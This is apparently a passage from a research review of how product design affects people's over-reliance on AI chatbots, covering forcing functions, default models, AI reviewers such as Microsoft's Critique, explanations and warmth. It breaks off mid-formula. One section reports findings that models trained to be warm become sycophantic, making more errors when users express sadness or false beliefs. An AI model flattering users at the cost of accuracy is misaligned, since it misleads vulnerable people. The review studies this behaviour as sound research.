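Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average differences were small. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with the ordinary ones. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

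The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The designs may partly explain this correlation, but people who generally trust AI may also give higher ratings and check less whichever design they use.

The forcing designs may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed mental effort, a trait called "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs increased the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed mental effort more, and from 3% to 6% among those who enjoyed it less. The second increase was not statistically significant.

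The two groups' gains were more similar when they only had to identify the right ingredient. Success rates rose from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. This may be because the forcing designs got most people to look for the AI's mistake, but some were less willing to make the effort to find the best replacement.

#### A first answer in a writing task

Asking people to answer first may work differently when they are writing, because they can keep both their own answer and the AI's. Earlier experiments that varied when doctors and essay writers used AI also had mixed results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people each completed eight tasks, using AI text to write answers based on a reference document. Some of the AI text contained invented information. The answers were meant as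 training examples for a human resources chatbot.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested three forcing functions, "Highlighting", "Formulate" and "Read First". These improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented information. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted, so the finished answer could contain both the correct information and the error.

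### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools show a plan before they carry out a long task. The user can catch a mistaken approach early, but may approve the plan without thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. They asked 214 people in the UK and the US to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

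One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as over-reliance.

People who answered the assumption question had the lowest over-reliance rate, and those who answered the "what if" question had the highest. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than none. Under-reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups.

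The experiment may underestimate the value of such questions. Even people in the "Proceed" group had to rate how ready the AI's work was and write feedback on it, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. These tasks and the bonus probably made them more careful than ordinary users.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption question was the most effective, but their appendix contains figures that seem to contradict this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they report the following accuracy rates:

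| Questions about the plan | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumption | 33% |
| Assumption and "what if" | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| "What if" | 58% |

Ghosh and colleagues may have coded right judgements as wrong, and wrong ones as right, in this analysis. People were less accurate on tasks with planted errors in the unadjusted results, but more accurate on them in the adjusted results. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumption question and 48% without questions. Even then, the evidence would be unclear, because the appendix gives p = 0.002 for one test of this difference and p = 0.33 for another.

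Asking both questions together did not significantly reduce over-reliance. People found the combination more helpful than either question alone, but more mentally demanding than the assumption question alone.

### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

In August 2026, Chen and Gero compared six kinds of friction with an ordinary chatbot. They asked 24 people to write short paragraphs on subjects such as nuclear power and genetic modification, one with each design and one without AI. Afterwards, the participants tried to recall what they had written and to recognise their own sentences among similar ones.

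The table shows how much each design raised participants' sense that the writing was their own, on a five-point scale, and whether it significantly improved their memory compared with the ordinary chatbot.

| Design | Rise in ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Users hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |
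| Users move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| Users write at least 20 words and get a reply about half as long | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | No | No |
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |

All six designs increased participants' workload and the time they took. Participants needed an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes, and the chatbot that only asked questions added 2.96. On average, all six designs also took longer than writing without AI.

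People's reactions to the extra work depended on what it was for. Some found the chatbot's questions useful for developing an argument, but one participant who already had an argument wanted supporting information and found the questions frustrating. Another problem arose with the designs that hid the reply, where one participant reported becoming preoccupied with the sudden loss of information instead of developing their ideas.

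Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. Participants wrote about their opinions, and the researchers didn't plant mistakes in the chatbot's replies or check the paragraphs for errors. Better memory and a stronger sense of ownership suggest that people were more involved in the writing, but someone can remember a false claim and feel that it is their own. Users have fewer wrong answers to accept when a chatbot only asks questions, but they also don't get correct answers from it.

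Some participants satisfied the rules without doing the extra thinking. To reach the 20-word minimum, one added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new requests. Chen and Gero had already added a check to stop people from repeating words. People who use a product every day would have more time to find such shortcuts and share them.

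## Can the product check its own answers by default?

Disclaimers, highlights and forced pauses leave the checking to users, who often don't do it. A company can instead try to reduce errors before the answer appears by turning on web search automatically, switching everyone to a more accurate model, or having a second model review what the first one wrote. These defaults help even people who never open a source or a settings menu. But people who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them, which would cancel some of the benefit.

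### Automatic search and better default models

Web search made chatbots much more accurate in Suzgun and colleagues' test. The questions were about that day's news, so the gain is probably smaller for facts that a model could have learned in training.

A model with access to search may still use it badly. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents, which are programs that search repeatedly and then write a report. Two of them, including one built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to zero for citations because they rarely tied claims to specific sources. On *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% when it could search the web and run code, while Perplexity's own research product scored 70.5% with the same model. Perplexity had an interest in that result, but the gap suggests that how a product organises its searching and checking matters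 too.

A company can also make answers more accurate by replacing the default model. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, OpenAI found that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. In August OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, and Plus and Pro users to an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own test of financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

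OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include the error rates behind these percentages. If 20% of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses contained an error, Luna's rate would be 7.6%, or about one response in 13. If GPT-5.5 Instant's rate was 5%, Luna's would be 1.9%, or about one in 53. A user of Luna would have much more reason to keep checking its answers in the first case.

The May and August figures also can't be multiplied to get the total improvement, because one counts claims and the other counts responses. Counting responses makes short answers look better. OpenAI designed the new Sol to leave out unhelpful detail, so fewer of its responses may have contained an error partly because they made fewer claims. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6, so the August figures are better evidence of what one change of default can achieve than of how accurate ChatGPT is now.

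### How Microsoft's Critique works

Microsoft's Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports from the web and a user's work files. In March 2026 Microsoft added a review step called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The first model plans the task, searches for information several times and writes a draft.
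2. The second model checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a reliable source and a precise citation.
3. The second model improves the report, without taking over as a second author.
4. The user receives the improved version.

An unsupported claim can't mislead the user if Claude removes it. But the user gets a polished report without a list of what Claude changed or doubted, so they have no help finding the weakest parts to check.

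Council, another option in Researcher, shows more of the disagreement. GPT and Claude each write a full report, and a third model summarizes where they agree and differ. Users can start by checking the differences, but they have more to read, and both models can make the same mistake.

At launch, Critique ran by default whenever users left the model menu on "Auto". Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher* (2026), originally described it this way, but on 29 April Microsoft edited the notice to say that Critique runs when the user selects "Critique". In its instructions for the feature, Microsoft also tells users to pick it from the menu. However, Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* still described Critique as automatic in August.

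Most Copilot users can't get Critique. It is a preview for organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and an administrator must first allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft planned a general release for July 2026 but has since moved the date on its roadmap to December. For many office workers, whether their employer allows Anthropic's models will matter more than the setting in the menu.

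### What did Microsoft's test measure?

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, which has 100 research tasks based on real requests to Perplexity. An AI model grades each report against a list of about 39 criteria. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's product with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO results. Microsoft reports this as a 13.88% improvement. Microsoft tested its own product and took Perplexity's score from the DRACO paper.

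These figures imply scores of about 57 for Researcher and 50 for Perplexity. The same Perplexity system scored 70.5 in the main DRACO results. The scores differ because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded Microsoft's comparison, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded the main results. *DRACO* found that the systems ranked in the same order whichever model graded them, so Researcher's lead may still be meaningful. But a score of 57 doesn't mean that 57% of a report is correct.

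The comparison with Perplexity also can't show what the review step adds, because the two products differ in other ways. Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model version of Researcher is more useful. Critique raised the scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58, and all three gains were statistically significant. The gains were significant in eight of ten subject areas, but not in academic questions or searches for hard-to-find facts.

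Even the gain in factual accuracy doesn't show how many mistakes Claude removed. Each DRACO task has, on average, 20.1 accuracy criteria that reward a report for getting something right and only 0.4 that penalise it for getting something wrong. A reviewer could therefore raise the score by adding missing facts, while leaving in a false claim that none of the criteria cover. The better presentation could also make people less careful. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, users questioned Claude's reasoning less when it had produced a document, code or something similar.

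### How many mistakes does an AI checker miss?

An AI reviewer can approve false claims. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a tool called Auto Check to help them check articles based on data. The tool was nearly always right about accurate claims. For misleading claims, it gave the right verdict in only 12 of 29 cases (41%) and labelled most of the others "verified". Participants gave the right verdict in 15 of the 29.

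Users would learn very little from such a tool's "verified" label. Suppose that 10% of an article's claims are misleading, and that the tool approves every accurate claim and 59% of the misleading ones. About 6% of the claims labeled "verified" would then be misleading, only slightly lower than the original 10%, but a reader might take the label to mean that a claim was safe.

Fifteen of the participants let Auto Check look for problems first and then added their own checks. This is a sensible way to save time if the tool finds most of the errors, but it could draw attention away from claims the tool has wrongly approved. The study was small, and Auto Check did a different job from Claude in Researcher, so the 41% isn't an estimate of how well Critique works. Using models from two companies may help, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes, but both can rely on the same bad source.

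### What if people check less?

The number of wrong answers that people accept depends on both the product and the user:

wrong answers accepted = error rate × share of wrong answers accepted.

The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if a better default made people less careful.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of these accepted | Wrong answers accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
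| Original default | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Much better default | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Slightly better default | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

With the much better default, people accept 40% fewer wrong answers in total, even though their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, rises from 60% to 90%. A company that looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the change had done harm. With the slightly better default, people accept more wrong answers than before. If the over-reliance rate rises from 60% to 90%, the product's error rate has to fall by more than a third for people to accept fewer wrong answers in total.

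Complacency can do only limited damage, because at worst people accept every wrong answer. If errors fall by 62%, as OpenAI reported for Luna, 38% of them remain, so people who already accepted more than 38% of wrong answers will accept fewer in total, even if they stop checking. Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, so an improvement of that size would almost certainly have helped them.

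The danger is greater for people who catch most mistakes. If a model were wrong 10% of the time, someone who accepts only 20% of wrong answers would accept 2 per 100 questions. If the error rate fell by 62% and they stopped checking, they would accept all 3.8 remaining wrong answers. A better default could therefore help a casual user while making a careful lawyer or pharmacist less accurate.

This calculation assumes that people ask the same questions as before. If they trusted the much better model enough to ask it twice as many, they would accept 7.2 wrong answers instead of 6, though they would also get many more right ones. They might also start asking about more serious matters. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, in which case people would accept a larger share of them even if they were just as careful.

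### Do people relax when the AI is good?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias" as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Fewer visible mistakes could make this worse, because mistakes remind people to be careful. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of AI users said they had received an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. In their experiment, people who had seen a confidence signal lowered their trust by an average of 1.42 points out of 5 when they learned that the answer was wrong, but raised it by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. A more accurate model gives people fewer occasions to lower their trust in this way.

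In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less attentive. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications, some of them with recommendations from an algorithm. Dell'Acqua randomly varied how good the recommendations were. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort on them. Recruiters with the worse AI were also less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard D3's account.

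This matches the table's last row, where people do worse with a better system. But the recruiters used an algorithm that scored candidates, not a chatbot, and the size of the effect would depend on how much better the good AI was. The result shows that a more accurate system can make final decisions worse, but not that it usually will.

The closest test of how people act when they know something has already been checked comes from factory work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half the students worked alone, while the others saw red marks supposedly added by a robot that had inspected the boards first. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds but missed five of the 24 in the last.

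People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2, so those working after the robot missed about twice as many. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. A company that measured only clicks or reading time could miss this complacency.

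The robot may still have improved the inspection overall, even though the human part of it got worse. If people working alone missed 16% of all 24 defects in the last round, as they did with these five, they would have missed about 3.8. People with the robot missed 1.7, assuming they kept all of its correct marks.

The first checker's reliability seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of inspections by two people, notes that earlier research found that people did not slack off when their partner was moderately reliable, and that a poor partner could even make them work harder. This fits Dell'Acqua's result and means that complacency may become a bigger problem as AI reviewers improve.

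### Learned dependency

People may also become less careful as they keep using AI. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied "learned dependency", which they define as habitual reliance on AI that builds up through repeated use. They ran one experiment with 338 students and another with 563 people recruited online.

Each participant saw a hospital's original discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. Some AI versions were accurate, while others had wrong medical details in three places (six in the second experiment). Participants rated how much they trusted the AI's text and how much they depended on AI, each on a five-point scale.

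People generally trusted the accurate versions more than the inaccurate ones, but the difference shrank with each extra point of dependency, by 0.40 points in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. In the second experiment, people with average dependency trusted the accurate versions only 0.20 points more. If the relationship is linear, that difference would disappear for someone whose dependency was about 0.44 points above average.

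The participants could have found the errors by comparing the two texts on the screen. Bold type on key passages didn't help them, even in the second experiment, where it marked all six places that contained errors in the inaccurate versions.

These results don't show that using AI made people worse at judging it. Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned the accuracy of the text but not people's dependency on AI, so people who already trusted AI may have come to use it more. The trust and dependency questionnaires also overlapped. In the first experiment the researchers couldn't clearly separate trust from dependency, and in the second the trust questions included general statements such as "I trust AI tools". They also didn't measure whether anyone would have followed the wrong instructions. To test whether a more accurate default creates dependency, a company would need to give some users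 the better model for several months, then compare how well they and other users caught the same planted mistakes.

### What does a "checked" label do?

A label that says an answer has been checked could add to users' complacency. In a small interview study, *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers tried an AI tool with three features for checking its output: sources, a double check and a comparison. They trusted the tool more because it had these features. One participant said that even without a double-check result, being able to compare answers made the tool more trustworthy. That may be reasonable, but the features protect only the people who use them, and only if the checks catch errors.

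Labels can also replace the user's own checking. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course whose AI-written study materials carried an "expert-verified" label. Students' accounts suggested that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. They trusted the expert, whom they knew from tutorials, rather than the model. They might have treated the label differently if it had meant that another AI had reviewed the materials, since there would have been no expert to trust.

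The students' approach was sensible as long as the expert did the checking. But a university can produce AI materials much faster than an expert can read them, and a model update can introduce new kinds of mistakes. The label could then stay the same while the checking behind it became superficial. *Verified, not generated* recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when. A product with an AI reviewer could similarly list the claims it checked, the passages it compared them with and any remaining doubts.

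Showing users the evidence may be safer than having an AI explain why the answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people judged AI answers faster with either retrieved passages or AI-written explanations, without becoming less accurate overall. But the explanations were associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. An AI reviewer that shows users the relevant passage would let them judge the answer themselves instead of just trusting a second model's conclusion.

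## How do explanations, length and warmth affect reliance?

Chatbots often explain their answers at length and in a friendly tone. Developers may only intend this to make answers clear and pleasant, but users also take it as a sign that an answer is right. Explanations help people judge whether a claim is true, but wrong ones can mislead them badly. Extra length raises people's confidence without helping them spot mistakes, and there is some evidence that a warm tone makes people agree with a chatbot more.

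### Do explanations show how sure the model is?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

For multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, the researchers measured confidence as the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they used the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to its own answer being true. Participants saw each answer and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The main experiments had 301 participants, who judged 40 answers each.

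Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. If people are 90% sure on average about the answers in a band and 60% of those answers are right, the gap is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

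| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| The model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People's confidence, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People's confidence, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| The model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's confidence, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
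| People's confidence, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated them fairly well, so the explanations left out useful information. With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they were no better at picking out its mistakes.

The experiment probably exaggerates how overconfident people are in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 85% of the time on a broader sample of the trivia questions.

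### Do longer explanations make people more confident?

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation but kept the model's answer the same. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers either.

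Steyvers and colleagues suggest that long, convincing explanations may be a side effect of training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer detailed answers. If so, a developer could end up with a default that inflates users' confidence without choosing it.

A detailed answer can also hide what is missing. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. People could request advice from GPT-4, but the researchers had removed a key step from each piece. Those who requested it wrote more detailed plans, probably because the advice was wordy, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

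The people who chose to ask for help may have differed from the others in other ways. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people saw the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

### What if the wording matches the model's confidence?

To test whether better wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People saw these regardless of how confident the model was. The researchers then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" anything higher.

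As the table shows, people's calibration and discrimination were better in the matched cases than with ordinary explanations. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations. People might do even better with practice in a real product with matched wording.

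Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. But when the researchers asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, it added that the correct answer was momentum.

The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording gave them a better idea of which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to correct them. It might be more useful to someone who can look up the doubtful answers.

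### When do explanations help people judge a claim?

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. One group of 16 saw only the claims, while the other four also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or some combination of evidence and argument. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

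The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single verdict was right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

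Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, versus two and a half for the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and did worse than those who had no help.

If these rates held, people would judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. That is a good case for explanations from an accurate model, unless its few errors would be especially harmful.

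Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim, so people sometimes chose the wrong side. On the same assumptions, showing both sides would be better than showing a single explanation only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. People who saw the passages with the explanation took longer than those who saw the passages alone, and were not significantly more accurate.

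The experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's reasoning from the effect of its verdict, because people who saw only the passages received no verdict. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, however, explanations made people more likely to accept the same AI answer.

Explanations sometimes revealed that ChatGPT's answer was wrong. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Contradictions like this were the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

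### Do people agree more with a warm chatbot?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested warmth when people could easily check the answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed its answer automatically, and for each person it was wrong on half the questions. People could question it further, press a "Web Search" button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

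About half of the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and a friendly opening and ending. People rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. The neutral chatbot had no instructions about its style, so people found even the model's default manner fairly warm.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio roughly 1.1 to 3.9). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

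Warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more, whether or not it is right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect on agreement was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same (0.66, p = 0.057). Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

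The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak. The analysis adjusted for ratings that people gave after seeing the answers, such as their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Warmth may have changed these ratings, which could bias the estimate.

#### Why did checking not solve the problem?

During the experiment, 87% of participants checked at least once, including those who only sent another message to the same chatbot. About 28% never opened an outside page. Even so, participants checked far more than people in Pew's data on Google searches. They had a small bonus for accuracy and a search button beside the question, and they knew the extension was recording their visits.

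People still depended heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when its answer was right as when it was wrong. Opening more web pages was not associated with better accuracy.

The choice of questions probably explains some of this. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's "wrong" answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and the expected answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right. People who searched could easily have found support for either year.

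Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages and more likely to question the chatbot itself. Warmth had no significant effect on any kind of checking.

People who opened more AI tools or AI summaries than others were more accurate. But individuals did no better on questions where they opened more of them than usual. This suggests that people who used several AI tools were already better at such questions, rather than that the extra tools made them more accurate.

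### Does a friendly tone make people open sources?

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) studied whether a chatbot's style affects how often people open its sources. At Delft University of Technology, they showed 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used emojis, humour and informal language, while the scientific version used technical terms and statistics. Each of the chatbot's three answers had two links, and one answer contained an error that the linked pages could correct.

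Degachi and colleagues report that two thirds of participants clicked no links. People loaded source pages more often with the friendly version, but style alone did not significantly affect how many different links they clicked. People with high health literacy, who find it easier to understand and use health information, clicked more with the friendly version, while those with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific version, perhaps because they found it harder to understand.

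The study was too small to support firm conclusions about these patterns. The analysis had 17 predictors for 57 people, and only 17 participants had low health literacy. It also produced an implausibly large coefficient of −71 for the style, which on the scale the researchers used would mean that page views differed by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Page views varied much more than the statistical method assumes, with a few people loading pages more than 20 times, so the tests probably overstate the statistical significance of the results.

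The two versions did not differ significantly in how often people agreed with the chatbot, how accurate they were or how much they trusted it. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect on any of these.

### Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same in both styles, but training a model to be warm can also change the facts it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, intending to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the results. They then compared the trained models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy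 theories.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The size of the increase depended on what the user added to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
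| A false belief | 11 points |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

The paper's summary describes increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages, but the averages are still large compared with the original error rates. They also suggest that a warm model is least reliable for some of the people who most need a correction, such as someone upset who has misunderstood a medical fact.

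Several further tests suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference in error rates.

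A company can also make a model warmer by changing its instructions, without training it. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses in reliability in two models. The largest increases in error rate were 14 and 12 points, when users stated false beliefs.

Warmth could therefore increase over-reliance in two ways, by making the model give more wrong answers and by making people accept a larger share of them. Suppose a neutral model is wrong 20% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers. They would accept 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. If warmth raised the error rate to 27.4% and the acceptance rate to 67%, they would accept about 18. This example combines uncertain results from experiments with different models, so it illustrates how the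 two effects could compound but doesn't predict what a particular product would do.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results don't show that a warm model has to be less accurate. They trained the models only on style, but a company could also reward accurate corrections. It could instead have the model work out the facts first and then adjust the tone, as Yazan and colleagues did for their experiment.

### What would people lose without explanations and warmth?

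A correct answer can still mislead people who misunderstand it. In the Delft study, the chatbot correctly listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, but one participant reasoned that these could cause dizziness and marked a false statement as true. Some participants also found the scientific version difficult to understand, which made it hard to decide whether to trust it. A clear explanation in everyday language could prevent such mistakes.

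Conversation may also help people find information they would otherwise miss. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people with low health literacy used a conversational search tool to find clinical trials online, which they had been unable to do before. Making a chatbot terse and technical to discourage over-reliance could leave some of these people unable to use it.

Explanations could also help people learn, because a reason is easier to apply to a new problem than a bare answer. A good explanation might therefore reduce reliance by leaving people with less need to ask. Si et al. and Steyvers et al. tested only how people judged the answers in front of them. To find out whether people had learned anything, researchers would need to test them later without the AI.

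Evidence is mixed on whether warmth keeps people using a chatbot. In the Delft study, participants were not significantly more satisfied with the friendly version (7.79 on average) than with the scientific one (7.57). Some found the friendly tone "nice", while others found it inappropriate for health advice. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and other research in which people more readily forgave errors by more human-like chatbots. Forgiveness may keep people from abandoning a useful tool after one mistake, but it could also keep them relying on one that is often wrong.

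The best tone may also depend on the subject and the user. Degachi and colleagues describe a study in which emojis improved people's ratings of a chatbot for mental wellbeing but lowered their ratings of one for physical health. In another study they cite, younger people bonded more with a chatbot that acted like an expert, while older people responded better to one that acted like a peer.

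## When is a slower, more careful default worth its cost?

Making a chatbot terser or colder would hurt some of its users, and most other careful defaults have downsides too, usually that they take more time. A careful default is worthwhile when the mistakes it prevents would have done more harm than the default does. Whether that is true varies from question to question, which is a problem when a product treats all questions alike.

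### A rule for when to check

A check pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

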